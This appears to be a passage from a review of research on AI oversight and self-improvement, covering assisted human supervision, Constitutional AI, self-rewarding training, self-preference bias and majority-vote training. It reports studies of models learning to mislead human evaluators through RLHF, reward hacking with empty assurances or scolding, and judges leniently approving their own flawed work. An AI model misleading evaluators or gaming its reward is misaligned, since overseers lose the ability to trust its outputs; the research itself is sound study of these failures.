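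Supervisors usually know a capable model's answer when they evaluate it, and they expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this situation in two experiments where participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers chose the questions so that OpenAI's GPT-3.5, asked directly, got exactly three of the four right. Participants made a first guess and then chatted with the model, using the questioning strategies that had seemed to help Bowman and colleagues' participants. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all the model's direct answers.

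Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but it made participants more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern with model judges. When the model chose which answer to defend, adding an opponent brought no consistent overall gain but helped where the model was wrong. That improvement may matter more than the average, because a supervisor's main job is to catch the model's errors. However, the human result comes from an exploratory analysis, and each participant saw only one question that the model got wrong.

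In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model simply supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that lies competently or is consistently mistaken.

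The second experiment gave people more time and let them use the web. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read a written answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options. The lists didn't help, as participants with them averaged 73% and participants without them 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

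After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and participants may have become more confident in the conclusion each time they confirmed one. An unbiased participant could make the same mistake if the true statements were easier to look up than the false one. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but under either, more research can make a supervisor more confident in a wrong answer.

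Recchia and colleagues also re-examined Bowman and colleagues' more encouraging results. On MMLU, assisted participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that participants may have answered the questions they knew themselves and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person has no skill at judging the model, but its advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know. The evidence that participants used it is indirect, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

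### Evidence with and without a verdict

Participants in the second of these experiments read a complete argument with a conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) varied how much of a model's work people could see. Its participants judged whether individual sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

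The fact-checker was more accurate than people overall. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers ran ten experiments on sentences of this kind, with about 72 people in each. One group worked unaided, and eight saw different combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The tenth saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate, as in a one-round debate.

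Only the combination of search results and selected quotations significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, people who saw the quotations answered correctly 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% unaided. When the verdict was wrong, they answered correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% unaided, which was not a significant difference. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did better when the verdict was right (86%), but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance, meaning that people trust the assistant when they shouldn't and make mistakes they would have avoided without it. The debate format neither helped nor hurt, possibly because people ignored it.

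Even the quotations made no significant difference once raters had more experience. In a later round, the more practised pool of raters scored 82.7% unaided on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Showing them the full reasoning with a verdict and a confidence score reduced their accuracy. Assistance that works in a single session may therefore be useless or harmful to people who do the job every day.

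A study in a legal setting had better results, even though its assistant did show a verdict. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a US court can rule for the other side by default, but it should first check that the claim meets certain legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles has about four minutes of staff time for each case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment. They then built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and links to the exact quotation or table in the court filings.

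After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. On average, the assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement and took 26% less time. They followed some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

The improvements were largest for requirements that involved a lot of searching, such as the balance of the debt, where errors fell by 62%. The date of a last payment may take minutes to find in a 55-page file but only seconds to confirm once a link leads to it. The students knew how to read the evidence and mainly needed help finding it, much like the judges who couldn't see the story. The gains in accuracy and speed were not statistically significant for the chain of ownership of the debt, which takes more reasoning.

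This difference may explain why a verdict did less damage here than in the fact-checking study. The answer to most of the legal questions was in the file, whereas a quotation from the web may be irrelevant or untrustworthy. The legal assistant was also right about 93% of the time, so there were fewer errors to copy. But citations don't guarantee careful checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

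The trial provides weaker evidence on how well assistance helps people catch the most serious defects. Assisted students rejected nine of the 11 cases they reviewed that should have failed outright (82%), and unaided students rejected eight of 11 (73%). The study's website also recorded any requirement left unfinished after ten minutes as satisfied, which may have put the slower, unaided students at a disadvantage.

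### Splitting the task into smaller questions

People who ask a model to write software often know what they want but not how to specify it. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a system that interviews the user before any code is written.

The system starts with a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing website, and divides it into a tree of topics. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also say that a question doesn't matter or is too hard to understand. After each topic, the system summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree. A model then uses the preferences to write a requirements document, which describes what the software should do. The experiment follows the sandwiching design, with an expert evaluator measuring how many of the intended requirements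 the document satisfies.

With GPT-5, the documents produced through the interview satisfied 67.0% of the requirements, compared with 50.3% after an ordinary conversation and 48.1% with no conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 35.9% after an ordinary conversation to 55.4% after the interview, which is the 54% relative improvement that Zhou and colleagues report in their summary. But the ordinary conversation had made Gemini's documents worse, and a Gemini coding tool reached 46.4% from the initial request alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the interview reached 61.8%, only two points above the equivalent tool's 59.7%.

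Models played nearly all of the human roles. The simulated user's instructions included the requirements for the document, so it always had a detailed specification, which real users often lack. One human non-expert tried the system on ten cases, and the documents again improved as the interview went on. This is encouraging, but a test with one person can't show how well the method works for people who are vague, inconsistent or impatient.

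Decomposition can also leave out what matters. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini break difficult questions into parts, answer each part and refer the ones it was unsure of to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points over unaided people on QuALITY and by 10 points on factual questions that require a web search, but it didn't rise on three sets of tasks that involved detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the parts covered a conversation's topic rather than whether anyone in it was being deceptive. If so, someone could answer every part correctly and still miss the deception. Each set contained at most a few dozen questions, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

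### Training on a judge's approval

In most of these experiments, nobody had trained the model to win the judge's approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions and write programs, using the kind of imperfect reward that human feedback provides. The models became better at persuading human evaluators that their output was correct, even when it was wrong.

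After training for approval had produced convincing wrong answers, the researchers repeated the training with a perfect reward, which the model received only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the reward didn't depend on how well the model explained its answers, so evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure.

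Later work suggests that a critic could make a judge's approval a better training reward. Approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the error. In the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues found a benefit, the critic lowered judges' rate of approving wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and left their rate of rejecting correct ones about the same. But the models that wrote these solutions had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. A model that had been might learn to produce errors that the critic misses.

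Zhou and colleagues trained a model on feedback from simulated users about its questions rather than its answers. They penalised the interviewing model whenever the user replied that a question didn't matter. The share of requirements satisfied rose from 52.7% to 53.6%, and to 55.9% when they added a reward based on expert evaluation. But on the three parts of the document left out of training, user feedback alone lowered the average from 50.0% to 48.7%. It raised the average by about one point when GPT-5 wrote the documents. Rewarding relevant questions gives a model less opportunity to pass off a wrong answer as a right one, but gains this small are weak evidence that the method works.

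### Beating both the person and the model

An assisted person should do better than the same person without help, or the assistance is useless. They should also do better than the model alone, because otherwise developers could get equally good supervision for less money by using the model's own verdicts. This second requirement is much harder to meet. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. According to Jain and colleagues, McAleese and colleagues' code critic outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

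| Accuracy (%) | Person alone | Model alone | Person and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, chat | 55 | 75 | 71 |
| Recchia and colleagues, web research | 73 | 75 | 74 |
| Xu and colleagues, questions where the model was unsure | 28.4 | 37.7 | 38.3 |
| Worledge and colleagues, average of seven requirements | 88 | 93 | 94 |
| Jain and colleagues, all sentences | 80.6 | 87.7 | 91.3 |

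The 73% for people doing web research alone comes from a separate group of ten people, whose scores ranged from 50% to 90%. In Worledge and colleagues' trial, assisted students beat the assistant on six of the seven requirements, but the researchers did not show that this advantage was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues showed participants the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. Participants improved mostly by adopting correct suggestions, which does little to protect them from the model's errors.

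Jain and colleagues had the clearest success, by dividing sentences between the fact-checker and people. They accepted the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62%. For the remaining 280 sentences, they used the majority vote of people who had seen the search results and quotations. This combination was significantly more accurate than the fact-checker alone. The improvement came entirely from sentences on which the fact-checker was weak, and its confidence indicated well which ones those were.

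Xu and colleagues tried a similar division of work on nearly 1,600 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception, with unaided people answering the questions that the method assigned to them. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect choice between their answers would have reached almost 78%. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence gave little indication of which questions people should answer.

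## Training a model on its own critiques and preferences

Self-enhancement replaces most human judgments with the model's own, so it depends on how well the model can tell its good outputs from its bad ones. Xu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5-mini shows that developers can't assume a model has this ability. Constitutional AI, self-rewarding training and meta-rewarding training, published between 2022 and 2024, established the approach.

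### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harmful outputs. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and started from a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless.

In the first stage, the model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. One prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Next they told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advised against hacking. They repeated the critique and revision four times for each prompt, using a randomly chosen principle each time.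 Finally, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts and the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model, usually a pretrained language model, receives both answers and one of the principles, then assigns each answer a probability of being the less harmful one. These probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, become the preference label. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 182,831 such comparisons, together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the training was the same as in RLHF.

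Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant to be more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm, and it almost never evaded sensitive questions. But the comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. Too much training also led to mild reward hacking, in which the model scolded users or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers.

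The critiques mattered little for large models. The largest model often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, and its revisions scored almost as well for harmlessness when it rewrote the answer without a critique.

### Self-rewarding training

The reward model in Constitutional AI stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so its judgments don't improve along with the model being trained. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model to write answers and judge them, so that training might improve both skills. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging.

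Suppose one prompt in a round is "Why does bread dough contain salt?" The model writes four answers and scores each out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Its scores vary, so it scores each answer three times and takes the average. If the averages are 4.3, 4.0, 3.3 and 2.3, the first answer becomes the winner W and the last becomes the loser L. The other two are not used. If the best and worst answers tie, the prompt produces no training data.

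The pair then trains the model through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ the probability that it gave the same answer at the start of the round. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^(−d))], where d = β × (ln [p(W) / p₀(W)] − ln [p(L) / p₀(L)])

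This is the reward model's formula for the chance that a judge prefers one output to another, with β × ln(p / p₀) in place of the score r. At the start of the round p equals p₀, so d is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1, so if training makes W ten times as likely and L a tenth as likely, d rises to 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49. As with a reward model, correctness affects training only through the judge's choices, so a fluent but false explanation would become more likely if the judge scored it highest.

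The researchers ran two rounds of this self-training. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2 test, and preferred the model's answers 9.9% of the time before the first round, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. A small human evaluation by the researchers also found improvement. But the answers more than doubled in average length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the higher scores. The model improved less in mathematics and reasoning, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

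The model also became a better judge. It agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs of answers before self-training and 81.7% after two rounds. But a version trained without the 1,630 judging examples, which the researchers had checked against human rankings, agreed on only 65.1%. The examples improved the model's judging far more than self-training did.

### Meta-rewarding: judging the judgements

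*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a step intended to train the judge as well. The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller model that could already follow instructions. For the question about bread, the model would now write seven answers and judge each one 11 times. As before, a high-scoring answer and a low-scoring answer form a training pair. To stop answers from getting longer, the procedure picks the shortest answer scoring near the top as the winner and the longest answer scoring near the bottom as the loser.

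The model then returns to the answer whose 11 scores varied most. Acting as a "meta-judge", it compares the judgements two at a time and decides which one applied the scoring instructions more accurately. It does this for up to 55 pairs, each in both orders. The judgements ranked best and worst overall form a second training pair, which trains the model to judge.

After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding training with the same length control reached 35.5%, so the extra step seems to have helped. The model's judging improved much less. When GPT-4 consistently preferred one of two answers, the model chose the same answer 56.0% of the time before training and 57.4% after the fourth round. Guessing would have given 50%.

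The judge's scores also rose when the answers had not improved. On answers from the original model, its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five after two rounds of judge training. The meta-judge had started to favour generous judgements, choosing the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Further improvement was also harder to detect because most scores were close to five.

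### What people still supply

All three procedures need human input. In each case people set the standard of judgement, and the starting model or its training data already reflected many human choices.

| | Starting model | Prompts | Standard of judgement | Other human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Trained on human feedback to be helpful | 42,496 harm-provoking prompts from people and 140,335 from a model | 16 principles | 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness |
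| Self-rewarding | Pretrained Llama 2 70B | From Llama 2-Chat 70B, prompted with examples | Five-point scoring instructions | 3,200 written answers and rankings of other answers |
| Meta-rewarding | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20,000 from Llama 2-Chat 70B | The same scoring instructions | Rankings of answers |

Constitutional AI replaced human labels only for harmlessness. People still decided which answers were helpful.

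### The generation-verification gap

It isn't obvious why a model should improve at all when its own grading adds no outside facts. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, explain this with a quantity that they call the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that a model f produces. A judge g scores these answers, and a weighting rule keeps or favours those with high scores. Write f_g for the resulting distribution of answers. The gap is:

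gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

In self-enhancement, f and g are the same model. Suppose it answers a question correctly 60% of the time and, as a judge, accepts 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its incorrect ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 48 correct ones and 16 incorrect ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are correct and the gap is 15 percentage points. If it accepted correct and incorrect answers equally often, 60% of them would be correct and the gap would be zero. If it accepted incorrect answers more often than correct ones, the gap would be negative.

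Training then teaches the model to produce answers like the ones it selected. If the new model's average quality is within a small error ε of that of the selected answers, the improvement from one round is within ε of the gap. A model with no gap can therefore gain at most ε from its own judgements, and a model with a negative gap gets worse. However, Song and colleagues saw some models improve by more than the gap on GSM8K, because fine-tuning had taught them to put answers in the required format, so the test counted more of their correct answers.

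The gap is positive only when judging answers is easier for the model than producing them, which isn't true of every task. On trivia questions, the largest model tested, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% correctly, but selecting among its answers improved accuracy by less than one point, because recognising a correct answer requires the same knowledge as producing it. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is far simpler than finding one, the same model had a gap of 17 points, although it answered only 9% correctly without selection. Smaller models in the same family had no meaningful gap on these puzzles, probably because checking a grid still takes some reasoning.

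Repeating the procedure shrinks the gap. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied. A single answer was more likely to be correct than before, but a large batch was less likely to contain a correct one. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise some rare correct answers and stopped producing them.

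In their tests with separate judges, the gap grew as the judge became more capable and shrank as the answering model did, with the other model held fixed in each case. It shrank because the stronger answering model's remaining errors were harder to detect. A positive gap is therefore not guaranteed when a weak judge oversees a strong model.

### Self-correction without outside help

Constitutional AI also assumes that a model can improve its answer by reviewing it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on reasoning problems. The model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

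Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the true answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, so the model could improve some answers on a second attempt. Without the true answers, it couldn't tell which answers needed replacing, and it was more likely to change a correct answer to an incorrect one than the reverse.

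Some other gains came from better instructions. In one writing test, the request for a revision contained more information about the task than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put this information in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered its score to 75.1. Better instructions may also explain why revision worked in Constitutional AI. The starting model had learned to be helpful even when a request was harmful, and the principles gave it a new standard for the revised answer. Asking a model to recheck its answer to a maths problem adds little, because the problem already specifies what the answer must satisfy.

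### Self-preference

A model's judgements can also be biased towards its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had eight models compare pairs of chatbot answers that people had already judged. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's answer. Some of the other models had little bias, and a few underrated their own answers.

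In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries of news articles from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning that changed how well GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries changed their preference for those summaries in proportion. On one of the two sets of articles, swapping the summaries' authorship labels also reversed the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

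Wataoka and colleagues propose a simpler cause. Most of the models they could examine gave higher ratings than people did to text that the models found predictable. Whether a model had written the text made little difference once they accounted for predictability. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so a preference for predictable text would look like a preference for its own. They could not test this on GPT-4, which showed the strongest bias but did not provide the necessary probabilities. Both causes may contribute. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of the answers and the judge's training data also affect the bias.

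The two explanations have different consequences for self-rewarding training, where all the competing answers come from the same model. If the model gave its own work a bonus, every score would rise equally, and the winner and loser would stay the same. If it preferred familiar text, it would favour the most typical of the four answers, which might make its answers less varied over time.

### Judging with rubrics

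Later work tried to make judgements more reliable by dividing them into smaller questions. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and the judge usually decides whether the answer meets each one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats a constitution as a set of general principles and a rubric as their application to one prompt. Models can also write the rubrics. In a baseline method in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge writes four to seven criteria from the prompt before it sees any answers. *EvoLM* (2026) trains the rubric writer and the answering model in turn, while the judge that applies the rubrics stays fixed.

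Self-preference persists even when the criteria are clear. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes a test. They counted how often each judge wrongly approved work that had failed a criterion. GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often when judging its own programs as when judging those of unrelated models.

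GPT-5 was still the most accurate judge of code in the experiment, with 97% of its verdicts correct. No error rate can exceed 100%, so a ratio of 20 means that it wrongly approved at most about 5% of the failures in unrelated models' programs. Favouritism may not fully explain its leniency towards its own programs. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it in the same way when checking the program. That would be as harmful as favouritism in self-training, because the model would approve the errors it is most likely to make.

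Rubrics reduced self-preference bias compared with asking a judge to choose between two answers. A majority vote of judges from different model families reduced it further but didn't eliminate it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. The bias was greater on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy.

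*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also found self-preference in medicine. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. Hiding the author's name does not seem to offer much protection either, since the judges were slightly less biased when the name was shown.

A judge with a small bias can do more damage in training than in a one-off evaluation, because the model has thousands of opportunities to learn what the judge rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the scores of a biased judge with those of a clean one during training. When the biased judge favoured certain wording or answers that praised themselves, its scores kept rising while the clean judge's scores fell or levelled off. This did not happen with every bias, possibly because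 the model rarely produced some of the rewarded behaviours.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw the same failure with a model that judged itself. They trained a small pretrained model on GSM8K and had it judge its answers with a single question, "Is the answer correct?" The reward depended on the probability the model gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the true answers. This rapid rise suggests the model already had most of the skill, and some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format.

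When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to insert empty assurances that this answer was the only logical conclusion. Adding three judges from other model families did not help, because the model found assurances that most of the judges accepted. Showing the judge the true answer in 1% of cases largely prevented the collapse.

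### Training a model to check its own work

The older self-correction experiments asked models to find their own mistakes without training them to do it. Training on mathematical problems with known answers may make finding mistakes harder. *FABSVer* (2026) reports that such training often leaves models overconfident in their own answers, and that several groups now train models to solve problems and check their solutions at the same time.

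In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which proof checkers such as Lean can't check. When asked to write a proof and assess it, their model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws, the same weakness that Huang and colleagues had described.

The researchers first trained the verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs. But a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score and justify it with a flaw that did not exist. The mathematicians therefore also rated the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers used these ratings to train a meta-verifier that checks whether the reported flaws are real. When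 the meta-verifier's judgement was added to the reward, its average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before.

The proof-writing model then had to assess each of its own proofs. The proof's score counted for 76% of its reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24%. A model that writes a worthless proof receives nothing if it calls the proof correct, and up to 0.24 if it identifies the flaws accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives the full reward of 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

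This overcame the failure of self-correction, at least for proofs. The model's proofs improved with more rounds of review, and the ones it rated highest were much better than its average proof. These gains were measured with the researchers' own verifier, so they are weaker evidence than the competition results, which mathematicians graded. For the competitions, the model generated many proofs for each problem and kept revising the best until one passed 64 separate checks or it ran out of attempts. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant.

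The meta-verifier has the same role as the meta-judge in meta-rewarding, but it was trained on human ratings to recognise real flaws. The model in meta-rewarding had no such ratings to learn from and came to prefer high scores almost every time. To keep improving the verifier as the proofs became harder to check, Shao and colleagues ran it many times on each new proof, kept the flaws that the meta-verifier confirmed, and used the results as training labels. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling completely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

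These results do not show that training removed self-preference. The model learned to criticise its proofs more honestly, but Shao and colleagues did not test whether it was more lenient with its own proofs than with equally good proofs by others. Checking also remains imperfect. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier trained on a similar meta-verification reward that accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all approve it. The verifier outperformed GPT-5.5, but its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 82.1 out of 100.

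The method is also easier to apply to proofs than to most fuzzy tasks. Mathematicians usually agree on whether a step follows from the previous one, so their ratings can be used to train a verifier to recognise real flaws. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) relies on the same feature of mathematics when it has a model judge each step of its reasoning separately. A doctor's explanation to a frightened patient can't be divided into steps that are each valid or invalid, and experts may disagree about whether its tone was right.

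## Training a model on agreement among its own answers

Some self-enhancement methods use agreement among a model's own answers as the training signal, so nobody has to write a rubric or judge each answer. Developers can check whether an answer agrees with the model's other answers to the same question, or whether its answers to many questions are consistent with each other. The approach relies on models being more consistent when they are right than when they are wrong.

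### Majority-vote training

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way, mostly on mathematics. The title stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answer from each. The most common answer becomes the label. The model then trains on 32 of the solutions, with a reward of 1 for each that ends in the label and 0 for the others. The updated model writes new solutions, and the process repeats.

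Training on agreement among its own answers raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult competition for American school students, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems. On MATH-500, it did almost as well as a model trained on the same questions with the true answers. It also improved on tests it hadn't trained on, so it wasn't just memorising answers. But its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. A smaller model gained 45 percentage points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest.

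At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels produced by the vote were correct, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. This can happen when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose the true answer is 204, and of 64 solutions, 10 end in 210, four end in 204 and the other 50 end in various other numbers. The label is 210, but those 50 solutions still correctly receive nothing, so only 14 rewards are mistaken. The high share of correct rewards is less reassuring than it sounds, because every solution that earns a reward on this question is wrong.

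### How a lead becomes a certainty

Scattering can't help if there are only two possible answers. Suppose a model has probability p of answering a particular question correctly, and its samples are independent. The chance that at least three of five samples are correct is:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of five answers is right about 68% of the time. If that chance is 40%, the majority is right only about 32% of the time. With 25 answers, the figures are about 85% and 15%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the general formula, which shows that as the number of answers grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% if each answer's chance is above 50%, and zero if it is below.

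Training increases the same lead. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out by how much. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the group includes the lead author of *TTRL*.) Let q be the probability of the answer that currently leads. If the researchers kept the label fixed and trained until the model stopped changing, the new probability would be:

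q_new = kq / (kq + 1 − q), where k = e^(1/β)

Here β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If k is 2, each round doubles the odds of the leading answer, so an answer that starts with a 60% probability rises to 75%, 86% and then 92%. If that answer is wrong, the chance of a correct answer falls from 40% to 25%, 14% and then 8%. In practice, training takes only a small step before the next vote, so the leading answer's probability rises more slowly. He and colleagues proved that it still approaches 100%, as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote and each step increases its probability.

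The effect of training on each question therefore depends on which answer the model already favours, which an average score can hide. Imagine a test of 100 two-option questions. The model answers correctly 60% of the time on 60 of them and 40% of the time on the other 40, so its average accuracy is 52%. If training makes the model always give the answer it already favoured, its accuracy rises to 60%, but it now gets those 40 questions wrong every time.

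Taking more samples reduces errors caused by chance. With five samples, a model that leans towards the right answer still produces the wrong label 32% of the time, and chance errors early in training can give the wrong answer a lead that further training increases. But if the model leans towards a wrong answer, more samples make the wrong label more likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these two sources of error and conclude that a wrong leaning is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. Their method limits only the damage from random variation in the samples.

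Other groups change when or how the vote counts. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong. This guards against wrong answers that win narrowly, but not against wrong answers that the model gives consistently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers, so a wrong answer can lose even if it is the most common. The tools provide evidence from outside the model, but this works only where a suitable tool exists.

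### Self-improvement as sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) describe self-improvement as "sharpening", in which training shifts probability towards responses that the model already rates highly. The training adds no outside information, but the model becomes more likely to produce responses that it could previously produce only some of the time.

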